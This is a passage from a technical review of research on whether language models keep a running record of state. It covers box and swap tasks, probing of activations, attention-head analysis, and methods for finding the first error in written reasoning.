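In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) avoided this by asking about an object that the last swap had moved. After four swaps, Gemma 4 26B located it 40% of the time with three objects, 52% with four and 71% with five. The task evidently didn't get harder with more objects, perhaps because each one moved less often, but it did get harder with more swaps, since the model was always right after one swap.

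### Eight kinds of transition

To see how errors arose, Yang and Ettinger compared the answers before and after each step. They sorted every fact into one of eight categories, based on whether the step changed it, whether the previous answer about it was correct, and whether the current answer was correct.

Suppose the latest step is "Open BOX-4 and take KEY-1". BOX-4 was closed until then, and BOX-7 has been open since an earlier step.

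| Category | Fact | Previous answer | Current answer | Correct now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct update | BOX-4 | Closed | Open | Yes |
| Not following updates | BOX-4 | Closed | Closed | No |
| Void action | BOX-4 | Open | Open | Yes |
| Dirty write | BOX-4 | Open | Closed | No |
| Maintained correctness | BOX-7 | Open | Open | Yes |
| Hallucinated update, incorrect outcome | BOX-7 | Open | Closed | No |
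| Dirty read | BOX-7 | Closed | Closed | No |
| Hallucinated update, accidentally correct | BOX-7 | Closed | Open | Yes |

The paper defines void actions, dirty writes and not following updates only through its diagram and plots. In a void action, the model's answer is correct because it had already reported the box as open before the step opened it. The diagram also has the label "error propagation", apparently for errors that follow an earlier one.

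Yang and Ettinger plotted these categories for invented symbols and two demonstrations. Dirty reads and hallucinated updates with an incorrect outcome both rose rapidly with more steps. Correct updates became less common, but maintained correctness fell much more. Accidentally correct answers increased. That increase and the fall in correct updates were both larger when the instructions were reversed.

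They infer that most of the new errors came from facts that should have stayed the same. But each step changes two facts and leaves 18 alone, so about 90% of errors would concern unchanged facts even if ChatGPT were equally likely to get any fact wrong. Their scale for maintained correctness runs from 15.5 to 17.5 facts per answer, which suggests that ChatGPT still got most of the unchanged facts right at later steps. It would be fairer to divide each count by the number of facts that could have fallen into that category.

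### Would a model without memory look different?

Yang and Ettinger probably used separate queries, in which case ChatGPT never saw its previous answer. But the names of the categories imply that it carried information from one answer to the next. "Dirty read" sounds like the model read back an old error, and "hallucinated update" sounds like it changed a stored fact.

In that case, a dirty read means only that two prompts led to the same mistake. ChatGPT might have overlooked the line about BOX-7 both times. If it found the line at step 4 but missed it at step 5, the error would count as a hallucinated update, although no stored fact had changed. Random sampling might also have produced a different answer to the same prompt.

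A hypothetical model answers every query from scratch and has the same independent chance of getting each fact wrong. The table shows the average number of facts in each category when that chance is 3% and when it is 7%.

| Category | 3% chance of error | 7% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained correctness | 16.94 | 15.57 |
| Hallucinated update, incorrect outcome | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| Hallucinated update, accidentally correct | 0.52 | 1.17 |
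| Dirty read | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Correct update | 1.88 | 1.73 |

For example, a dirty read requires two errors about the same unchanged fact. If each error has a 7% chance of occurring, the average number of dirty reads is 18 × 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.09.

All five categories move in the direction that Yang and Ettinger reported, even though this model has no memory and so cannot forget. Maintained correctness falls by 1.37 facts and correct updates by 0.15, but both fall by 8%. The first drop is larger only because there are more unchanged facts than changed ones.

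The imaginary model doesn't explain the rapid increase in dirty reads that Yang and Ettinger describe, because it produces very few of them. ChatGPT may also have made repeated mistakes about the same facts more often than chance would predict, but that could still happen without memory if a particular line or symbol was hard to read every time.

Yang and Ettinger recognize part of this problem. They note that retained errors would, in theory, be evidence of successful memory, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They also caution that some errors may only appear to persist, because hallucinated updates are common and each fact has few possible values. Each fact has only two, so any two wrong answers about it must be identical. A task with more possible answers would be more informative. If a model twice put a book into the same wrong box out of seven, coincidence would be less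 likely.

If the queries were part of one conversation, ChatGPT could have copied its earlier errors, and the categories' names would be more accurate. To confirm this, the tester would still have to correct the history and see whether the errors disappeared. Yang's dissertation repeats the analysis and the conclusion about memory without addressing this question.

### Changing one thing at a time

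Several faults can produce the same wrong answer, so a tester has to change the prompt in ways that affect one possible cause but not the others.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Ask for the state before any step | The answer is already wrong |
| Failure to find a step in the text | Ask what that step said | The model reports the wrong event |
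| Failure to apply a step | Give the correct previous state and one new step | The answer is still wrong |
| Long prompt | Add text that contains no updates | Accuracy falls |
| Long answer | Ask for one fact at a time | More facts are correct |
| Answer format | Ask for the same answer in another form | The errors disappear or change |
| Random variation | Repeat the same query | The answers differ as much as they do between steps |

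Yang and Ettinger's experiment already includes one of these changes. Every prompt inside the demonstration window gives the correct previous state, so ChatGPT's errors there can't be failures to retain information from earlier steps.

### Finding an event and updating a state

Dai and Fan's object task also tests whether a model can find an event in the text. They asked Gemma what the last swap was. In another question, they gave it the correct current state and asked where an object was. The table gives the results for four objects, with 48 histories for each number of swaps.

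| Swaps | Location of an object the last swap moved | Location of an object that never moved | What the last swap was | Location when the prompt gives the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 17% | 100% | 88% |

Gemma could find the last swap and usually answer a question about a location when it had the state in front of it. Dai and Fan conclude that it fails when updating the state. The results fit that explanation, but Dai and Fan didn't ask about the earlier swaps, which might have been harder to find. A failed update would also be a strange explanation for errors about the object that never moved, because its location didn't need updating. That location resembles the unchanged facts in Yang and Ettinger's task, which ChatGPT also sometimes got wrong.

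Wang Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, testing Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options in a single pass, without writing anything first. Each prompt contained a log of people joining and leaving projects. They asked Jev what happened to a person on a particular day and, in a separate question, which projects that person belonged to at the end.

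Jev answered every question about a single day correctly, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. It started making mistakes about the final state once that state depended on two updates, and after 16 updates its accuracy was 53% to 80%, depending on log length. It could evidently find each update when asked but didn't always use all of them together.

Of the model's 145 wrong answers, 134 matched an earlier state of the same person, and only three confused one person with another. This pattern seems to suggest that the person's old states interfered and that the records about other people were harmless. To check, Yang and colleagues changed the log but kept the same questions and answer options. They also tested Kev-4B, a small open model of the same type, on logs of up to 4,000 tokens.

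| Log with 16 updates for the person in question | Jev | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mixed with other people's records | 61% | 41% |
| This person's records only | 100% | 67% |
| This person's records together at the end, after everyone else's | 64% | 29% |
| The same arrangement, with essay text in place of everyone else's records | 99% | 67% |

Jev had no trouble combining 16 updates once the similar records about other people were removed, even though the log still implied all of the person's old states. Those records had therefore caused its errors, although it almost never gave another person's projects as its answer. Kev-4B also did better without them, but it still got a third of the answers wrong, so the same kind of error in Kev-4B also came from trouble combining the updates.

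Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, also found that models often gave outdated values, but they explained this differently. Their prompts repeatedly changed the word assigned to each of 46 categories, and models had to report the latest word for each. As the number of changes grew, the models increasingly gave older words from the same category, and eventually words that had never appeared in the prompt. Wang and Sun attribute the errors to interference from the old values, whereas Jev could handle a person's old values when nobody else's records were present.

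Supplying the state can mislead a model. Jev was always right when Yang and colleagues added a correct summary of the final state. When the summary left out the last update, Jev chose the outdated state in 61% to 100% of cases where it was an option, even though the log included the update. To test whether a model can apply a step, a tester should therefore say when the supplied state held, such as "after step 4". Otherwise, the model may reasonably treat it as the current state and copy it.

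These models had to answer without writing out any work. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, answered 77% of the questions with several updates correctly in a single pass and 96% when it could reason first. Finding where the calculation fails inside a model requires evidence from its activations.

### Long prompts and irrelevant text

The essay text in Yang and colleagues' logs barely hurt Jev's performance, which suggests that length alone wasn't the problem. *DSV-Mem* (2026) found something similar with long work conversations that include images and changes to documents. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy stayed between 45.3% and 48.3% with up to 96,000 tokens of irrelevant content added.

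Removing updates to the relevant information raised Gemini's average score across three types of question from 52.7% to 95.9%. The updates therefore made the task much harder, but the scores don't show whether the model failed to apply them or picked an old value from the conversation. Models also tended to do worse on questions that depended on more updates. This comparison grouped existing questions by number of updates, so those with more updates may also have been harder for other reasons.

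Irrelevant text isn't always harmless. In Serval's counter task, the model often lost count when unrelated prose and made-up codes appeared before each record. Serval then added either the correct count or neutral text with the same number of tokens:

| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Replies with the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral text | 19 of 20 | 43% |
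| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The correct count had an effect beyond that of adding text. But the reminder also drew attention to the counter, so Serval doesn't claim that the number alone caused that effect.

This text may have been more disruptive than Yang and colleagues' essays because its made-up codes resembled those in the real records, but Serval couldn't establish whether the codes' form mattered. A tester who adds padding should probably try both plain prose and text that looks like the steps, since either can make a prompt longer.

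Serval's experiment also shows how error categories can hide errors. The original scoring program gave each reply only one error label, so a reply with a wrong count was labeled a counter error even if the model had also added the numbers incorrectly. Serval had to score each part separately before comparing them. The irrelevant text affected the counter far more than the processing of the current record.

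### Long answers, formats and repeated queries

Yang and Ettinger asked for all 20 facts at once, so ChatGPT might have tracked more of them than its answers showed. Wang and Sun's experiment suggests that the number of answers requested could affect accuracy. They kept the list of updates the same length but changed how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it had to report all 46.

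Another possible explanation, besides the longer answer, is that the instructions named the categories to track at the beginning, so a model with two categories could ignore most of the list as it read. A test of answer length should name every category in the instructions for both versions, then ask for either one or all of them in the final question. In the box task, a tester could ask 20 separate questions about the same step and compare the combined answers with the list the model gives when asked for everything at once.

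Misunderstood instructions seem a less likely explanation for Wang and Sun's results, because accuracy still fell as updates accumulated even when models described the goal of the task before answering. The shape of the decline depended on the order of the updates. Accuracy fell gradually when the categories were mixed together, but when each category's updates came in one block, it stayed near perfect up to a certain point and then collapsed. A gradual or sudden drop is therefore weak evidence about the cause unless the tester has also varied the order.

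Sometimes an error seems to come from the answer format. Dai and Fan had models count long rows of identical items and found that some totals were exactly 100 too low, as if the model had made a mistake while writing the digits. They also asked for the totals in words and with spaces between the digits. Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers were exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases with ordinary numbers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. The final format therefore wasn't responsible, although the model could have made the mistake in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

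Repeating a query shows how much answers vary when nothing else has changed. Serval turned off random sampling and ran five of the sequences three times each, and the number of errors was the same every time. *DSV-Mem* used three runs and also reworded the questions, which changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Studying transitions also requires checking individual answers, because a model can change some of them and still get the same number right.

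To test whether random variation explains Yang and Ettinger's hallucinated updates, a tester could give ChatGPT the same step-5 prompt twice and check whether the two answers differ as much as its answers at steps 4 and 5 do. If ChatGPT changed its answer about an average of one fact that should have stayed the same in both comparisons, random variation would be enough to explain the apparent updates. If it changed its answers about many more facts between steps than between repeats, the new step must have affected its answers, and the tester could then vary that step's content and length to find out how.

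## Does a model keep a running record of the state before it is asked?

Suppose a model lists the contents of the boxes correctly after step 4 and incorrectly after step 5. It may have kept a record of the boxes as it read and updated it incorrectly at step 5, in which case the first error marks where the record became wrong. Or it may have kept no record and worked out each answer from the text only when asked. In that case, the first error reflects a failed search of a slightly longer text, not a faulty update.

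Yang and Ettinger's conclusion about ChatGPT's memory assumes that the model had a record of the state to remember. Its answers can't show whether it did, because a model will produce a state when asked, even if it didn't already have one. Other researchers have therefore looked for the state in models' activations, especially those from before the question.

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token's activations can take in information from earlier tokens but, in models like GPT and Llama, never from later ones. Once the model has processed a step, the activations for that step's tokens no longer change. If the model keeps a running record, the activations for each new step must therefore contain an updated version of the state.

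### Probing for the whole state and for one box

Tang and colleagues looked for such a record using Kim and Schuster's boxes. Their prompts don't indicate which box matters until the closing words, such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the activations for that final "the", with a separate probe for each of 100 possible objects. The table shows the results for CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the prompt mentions.

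| Probe | What it predicts about an object | Accuracy by chance | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Which of the seven boxes holds it, if any | About 0.12 | Below 0.3 |
| Queried box | Whether it is in the box named in the question | About 0.5 | Near 0.9 |

Other probes could detect which objects the prompt had mentioned, so the activations contained some information about the whole scene, but the probes couldn't recover which object was in which box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the facts about the relevant box in parallel when it reaches the question, rather than building up a representation of all seven boxes as it reads. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

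The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because a probe can score high by always predicting "not in the box." If a prompt mentions twelve objects and two are in the queried box, such a probe is right 83% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed in the box belonged there (precision).

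Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model stored an updated list of a box's contents after each operation on that box. They trained similar probes on the box numbers in the operations, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". These probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive predictions were right. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table because both sets of probes answer the same yes-or-no question. But the probes for the operations used only the last layer, which mostly serves to predict the next word. After "Box 1 contains the", the next word is an object from the box, but after an operation it is usually a full stop. The probes could therefore have missed a record in the middle layers.

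The model might instead have applied the operations one by one at the end, using successive layers. In that case, the older states of the box should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and the final state in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order, even though they restricted this test to prompts that the model had answered correctly.

That restriction matters because CodeLlama was bad at the task. With these bare prompts, it gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes in 13% of cases after one change and 29% after two. A model that usually fails might lack a record that a more capable model would have.

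If Tang and colleagues are right, a perfect list of the contents of all seven boxes wouldn't show that the model held the whole state at once, because it could look up Box 1, write down the contents, then look up Box 2, and so on. The same applies to ChatGPT's lists of 20 facts about boxes and keys.

### How the model adds and removes objects

To find out how CodeLlama gathers the facts, Tang and colleagues studied its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output for a prompt about different objects, then measured how much this changed the prediction. For objects that a prompt puts into a box, they describe a chain of four groups of heads:

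1. At an earlier mention of Box 1, heads in the early layers pick up the position of the object in that phrase.
2. At the "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to the earlier mention and collect this position.
3. At the final "the", other heads in the middle layers receive the position.
4. Heads in later layers go to that position and copy the object.

The chain works much the same way for an object in the opening description as for one added later. But CodeLlama often failed to list both the original and added objects. In prompts with one added object, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original objects or only the new one. This is easier to explain as an incomplete search than as a mistake in a single list of the box's contents.

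Removing an object works differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama was less likely to name the jar than other objects, even when the question was about another box. Probes could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the "2". When Tang and colleagues erased this signal from the activations at "jar", the model named the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no such effect. The model was evidently using a tag that marked the jar as gone, regardless of which box it had left.

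In the original task, each object exists only once, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail in three new situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
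| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is ambiguous because a reader might assume that the instruction gave the wrong box number. The pill example is not ambiguous, and both models still made the mistake. Erasing the tag restored the pill in 73% of CodeLlama's failures and 74% of Llama's, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It restored the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, perhaps because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama almost never made the peach mistake, so the larger model must take some account of order.

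Tests should include duplicate and returning objects. The original box task could not have exposed this fault, no matter how many steps it had.

### Models trained to give the state after every step

Complete states do appear in the activations of models trained to produce them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to follow rearrangements of three or five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them to train the models to output the order of the objects after every step, a task similar to intermediate-state probing.

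They considered several methods a transformer could use. Each layer could apply one rearrangement, but then 100 steps would need about 100 layers. A faster method combines neighbouring steps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and the model can work out that rearrangement without knowing where any object is. With eight steps, the first round combines steps into pairs, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and the third combines those two groups to cover all eight. A sequence of *n* steps takes about log₂(*n*) rounds, so seven are enough for 100 steps.

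Results from probing the activations and from changing them both fit this faster method. The share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the number of steps covered. To check which activations mattered, Li, Guo and Andreas ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first step, then copied the activations for an opening stretch of the sequence from one run into the other. At deeper layers, they had to copy a longer stretch to change the answer. They caution that the method requires these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the models used exactly this method.

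Some models first worked out, in their early layers, whether a rearrangement was equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then found the exact order by combining groups of steps. Even the order of the training examples could determine whether a model learned this shortcut.

Both types of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, after which accuracy fell sharply. In models with the shortcut, answers stayed correct about even or odd for longer than about the full order. The wrong answers alone can therefore sometimes give a tester a clue to the method.

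These models compute a state for every step, but the states aren't a running record in the ordinary sense. In the ideal version of the method, the model computes the state after step 7 by combining steps 1–3 with steps 4–7, and the state after step 8 by combining steps 1–4 with steps 5–8. It doesn't build the state after step 8 from the state after step 7, so it could get step 7 wrong and step 8 right without correcting anything.

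### Why the studies found different things

Neither study found a model that simulates the steps one by one. The studies differ on whether complete states appear before anyone asks for them, and the difference in training is an obvious reason. The rearrangement models had to output a state after every step. CodeLlama learned to predict ordinary text and code, where it rarely needs to know the contents of seven boxes at once.

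The tasks differ too. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have little need to track states when every operation names the object it affects. If the last sentence about the apple puts it in Box 1, its earlier locations don't matter. "Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" names no object, so a model has to work out what the boxes held before. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes this sort of distinction precise by grouping tasks according to the algebra of their updates. Rearrangements of five objects are among the hardest in this family, since a program can translate many other state-tracking problems into them. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

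The design of the model may explain the earlier evidence from BART and T5. In their 2021 study of beakers, Li and colleagues could read a beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that described it at the start. Those activations can reflect later instructions because the encoder that the study probed processes text in both directions, unlike CodeLlama, which processes it only from left to right.

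They also showed that these activations affected what the models wrote. They took one text in which the first beaker ends up empty and another in which the second does, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. If the models used this information, they should then treat both beakers as empty. The share of T5's next instructions that fitted two empty beakers rose from 38% to 75%, and BART's from 20% to 58%. So a model can hold a usable state for each object without storing the whole scene in one place.

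### States that appear while a model writes

When a model writes out its work, the text can contain the running record. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models work out the answer before they start writing their chain of thought (CoT), the steps that precede the answer. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model repeats the equations and works out that B is 5, then that A is 6.

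Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe for every token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe identified B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Once it was writing, the best probes identified each at least 97% of the time. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

The figure for B is well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing a digit, so some of the calculation may have started early, though it was far from finished. When a problem included an equation for C that wasn't needed, no probe found the value of C more than 44% of the time, before or while Qwen was writing. Qwen seemed to calculate mainly what the answer required, much as CodeLlama gathered facts only about the queried box.

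Replacing activations from the written steps with those from another problem could change the final answer, while replacing activations from the question had little effect. Kudo and colleagues take this as evidence that the written steps faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. But the format makes that result more likely, because the model copies the equations before solving them and no longer needs the originals by the time it answers. The same method could give a different result for a question that a model can answer without writing out steps.

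A model's activations can also contain a correct value that it does not write. When Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often found the right one a little earlier. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, examined such cases using sums of two three-digit numbers. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 800 sums, chosen so that it got the first digit wrong in half, and recorded its activations at the equals sign. Several kinds of probe could identify the correct first digit from these activations more than 90% of the time.

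Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations probably contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes learn to clean up. The probes might instead have been doing the addition themselves, but this is less likely because the numbers to be added were already easy to read at layer 5, while the correct sum became readable only much deeper in the model.

They also trained probes to detect whether the model was about to make a mistake. The probes were over 90% accurate on plain sums and, without further training, about 85% accurate on additions within written solutions to word problems. But when they told the model that a step looked suspicious and had it try again, it corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 errors the probe had detected.

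Reasoning models, which often try several answers before settling on one, show similar signals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the written reasoning of six such models into sections that each ended in an answer. They trained probes to predict from the last token of each section whether that answer was correct. On the MATH dataset, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

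The probe could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, though less accurately. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a section and 79% at the end. However, about 77% of the model's answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe was at the end of a section.

A practical test gives better evidence that the signal is useful. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85%. This cut the amount of text by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had been generating more text after its activations already contained good evidence that its answer was right. But a signal that an answer is correct contains much less information than a record of the state. It might reflect how easy the problem is, and it doesn't show which box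 the model has wrong.

### What probes can miss and what they can add

A probe can miss information that the activations contain. In the addition experiment, a probe that placed digits along a straight scale performed badly, while one that arranged them in a circle exceeded 90% accuracy on the same activations. A probe that gave each digit its own linear score did as well as the circular one. The low accuracy for the whole state in CodeLlama therefore shows only that one kind of probe could not find the state at one token. The model might store the state in another form or spread it over many tokens.

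More powerful probes have the opposite problem, as *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) demonstrates. Liu used simple stories in which people walk between rooms and carry objects. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the garden, the football is then in the garden too, although no sentence states this. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations gave an object's correct location 42.0% of the time.

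Liu then built a decoder that tracked each person's location and each object's holder from sentence to sentence, and used a fixed rule to locate the objects. It was 98.1% accurate when given Qwen's activations, and 98.5% accurate when given only Qwen's basic vectors for the words in each sentence, which contain nothing about the rest of the story. The decoder could do all the tracking itself, so its accuracy isn't evidence that Qwen had done any.

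Even a simple probe may detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. For example, probes reliably detected CodeLlama's removal tag at the box number, but erasing the tag didn't bring the object back into the answer. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

All these studies used models with openly available weights, the largest with 70 billion parameters and many with fewer than 10 billion. The leading commercial models might keep a fuller record or just be better at searching the text.

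The answer at step 5 shows whether the model could report the state correctly from that prompt, but not whether it had the state ready before the question. A tester without access to activations can get a hint by comparing two versions of the prompt, one that names the queried box before the steps and one that names it only after them. If naming the box early helps a lot, the model probably wasn't keeping a full record of every box.

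## How does this compare with other ways of finding the first error in written reasoning and agent runs?

In the box task, the tester writes the steps, so step 5 is the same whether or not the model was right about step 4, and a program can compute the correct state after every step. When a model solves a maths problem or works as an agent, it produces the steps itself, so a mistake at step 4 affects what it does at step 5. There may also be several correct ways to continue.

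Take a class of 28 pupils with 4 more girls than boys. The number of boys is 12, but suppose a model writes this solution:

1. Let b be the number of boys.
2. There are 4b girls.
3. Together, b + 4b = 28, so 5b = 28.
4. Dividing by 5 gives b = 5.6.
5. There are 6 boys.

At step 2, the model misread "4 more" as "4 times as many". Steps 3 and 4 are correct calculations that build on this mistake. The problem has no single list of reference states, because a model could just as well subtract 4 from 28 and halve the result. The tester needs another standard, such as a program that checks each step, the correct final answer, other correct solutions or another model's opinion.

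### Checking the written steps with a program

The arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues are the closest to intermediate-state probing, because the prompt specifies every operation. A procedure starts with two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two values that are already known. The model is asked to write every intermediate value as well as the final result. A program then checks each value, so the tester doesn't have to ask about the state separately.

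Across 15 models, average accuracy on the final result fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step ones. As mentioned earlier, for the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of steps before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. But the number of steps they got right before that error rose from four or five in the shortest procedures to about 27 in the longest.

Large numbers explain only part of the decline in accuracy. When no value reached 100, accuracy still fell from 60% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% on procedures of 85 to 95 steps. Missing answers also contributed, as the share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, while accuracy fell by 43.

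Written work can also suggest what kind of mistake the model made. If a result is wrong for the two values the model should have used but right for two others, the model probably used the wrong values. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but wrong or swapped values and skipped steps together rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

This method can mislead when a model's answer doesn't come from the steps it wrote. In one example, Mistral-7B answered 12, wrote out a correct calculation that ended in 8, and then gave 12 again. When all of this model's written steps were correct, its answer was right only 3.5% of the time. Seven models also reached the correct result despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of cases.

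The prompt may have encouraged models to answer before doing the work, because Panda and colleagues asked for every step but also required the output to contain only the answer. They scored the first answer in each reply. Some replies contained too little work to check. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-120b, wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its replies.

A program can check steps even when there are many correct ways to proceed. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles whose rules convert some resources into others, such as one A and one B into one D. To find a way to the goal, the model writes down each collection of resources it can reach and notes whether that collection is new or already on its list. It may explore everything one conversion away before going further, or follow one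 line of conversions as far as it goes. The checking program accepts either order because it replays the model's own search and checks each line against the rules and the collections found so far.

Li and colleagues replayed 24,000 responses and located 5,318 first errors. Of these, 92% occurred on lines where the model had to say whether a state was new. In 68% of all first errors, the model applied the right rule but labeled a new state as old or an old state as new. The model needs only the current state to apply a rule, but labeling a state correctly depends on every state it has found so far.

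The 92% also reflects how common these lines are, since they made up 57% of the lines that could have contained a first error. Dividing the errors by the number of opportunities gives the hazard for each kind of line:

| What the line had to do | Lines reached without an earlier error | First errors | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a new state | 928,999 | 2,761 | 0.30% |
| Recognise a state already on the list | 813,457 | 2,143 | 0.26% |
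| Choose the next state to explore | 639,587 | 63 | 0.01% |
| Write the final plan | 18,900 | 218 | 1.15% |

Writing the plan was about four times as likely to go wrong as labeling a state, but each search contains only one plan and many labels. Most first errors can therefore come from an operation that is less likely to fail on each attempt.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Another approach is to cut off a model's reasoning after each step and ask for its final answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write. They compared the early answers with the one given after the full reasoning. If the answer is the same from the start, the later text probably made little difference to it.

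A tester looking for errors would compare the early answers with the correct one instead. In the class problem, a capable model might answer 12 when stopped after step 1 and 6 when stopped after step 2, which would point to the misreading.

An early wrong answer doesn't always mean that the reasoning so far contains an error, because the model may not have finished. Suppose a tester stops a model after step 2 of the four-step three-box example and asks for the final contents. To answer, the model has to apply steps 3 and 4 without writing them down. Intermediate-state probing would instead ask what the boxes hold after step 2, which requires no further steps. With the same written work, the model could pass one test and fail the other.

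Later studies suggest that the usefulness of early answers depends on the model and the task. Kudo and colleagues' hidden-state probes usually couldn't find the solutions to small equation problems before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, so an answer at that point would often be a guess. Zhang and colleagues, however, could stop a reasoning model early with almost no loss of accuracy. Three of the models Panda and colleagues tested often gave an answer within their first 100 to 200 tokens and then continued at length. Cutting off the text after an answer can't show how the model reached it.

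### Sampling several endings

A tester can also stop the model after each step and let it finish the solution several times. This gives it room to do the remaining work. If V(k) is the share of endings that reach the correct answer when the model continues from step k, the drop at step k is:

drop(k) = V(k − 1) − V(k)

Here are invented results for the class problem, with ten endings from each point:

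| Steps kept | None | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The largest drop is 0.7, at step 2. The method finds the misreading without judging the content of that step, because it needs only the correct final answer.

OmegaPRM, the 2024 maths method mentioned earlier, combines this idea with binary search. It treats a partial solution as sound if at least one ending is correct. With few endings, this rule can reject a correct step. If the model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly, four endings will all fail 66% of the time, compared with 3% for 32 endings. The measured drop in success rate between two points is also uncertain. With ten endings at each point and success rates near 50%, its standard error is about 22 percentage points.

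An error can go undetected if the model later recovers from it. After a misreading leads to an impossible answer of 5.6 boys, for example, the model may return to the question and find the right answer, so V stays high after the misreading. V can also drop after a correct step if that step leads to a calculation the model often gets wrong.

The definition of success matters as well. Li and colleagues took 767 searches in which the first error was a reversed label and went back to just before the error. The model then continued four times with each kind of help:

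| Help before continuing | Whole search and plan correct | Final plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 87.1% |
| The correct label | 44.5% | 87.7% |
| The complete correct line | 45.4% | 87.7% |

The correct label greatly increased the share of error-free searches but made almost no difference to the final plans, because a search with one wrong label can still find a path to the goal.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a wrong label harms the plan. A search with a wrong label never counts as flawless, so the models must have got the label right about 36% of the time without help (16.5 ÷ 45.4). If the wrong labels in the other 64% of continuations account for the whole difference in correct plans, a wrong label lowers the chance of a correct plan by about one percentage point. A tester who scored only the plans would need thousands of continuations to detect such a small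 drop.

Li and colleagues also tried repairing ordinary written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra found 3,197 errors in failed solutions to difficult academic questions by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and suggested a correction for each. Adding a correction before the model continued raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was only 1.6 points, and the models often had further problems later in the solution.

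Most of these errors occurred on steps the models were able to do. When Li and colleagues turned each faulty step into a separate short question, the model failed at least two of four attempts in only 15.5% of cases. The separate question may have been easier, though, because it could include facts that were missing from the original reasoning.

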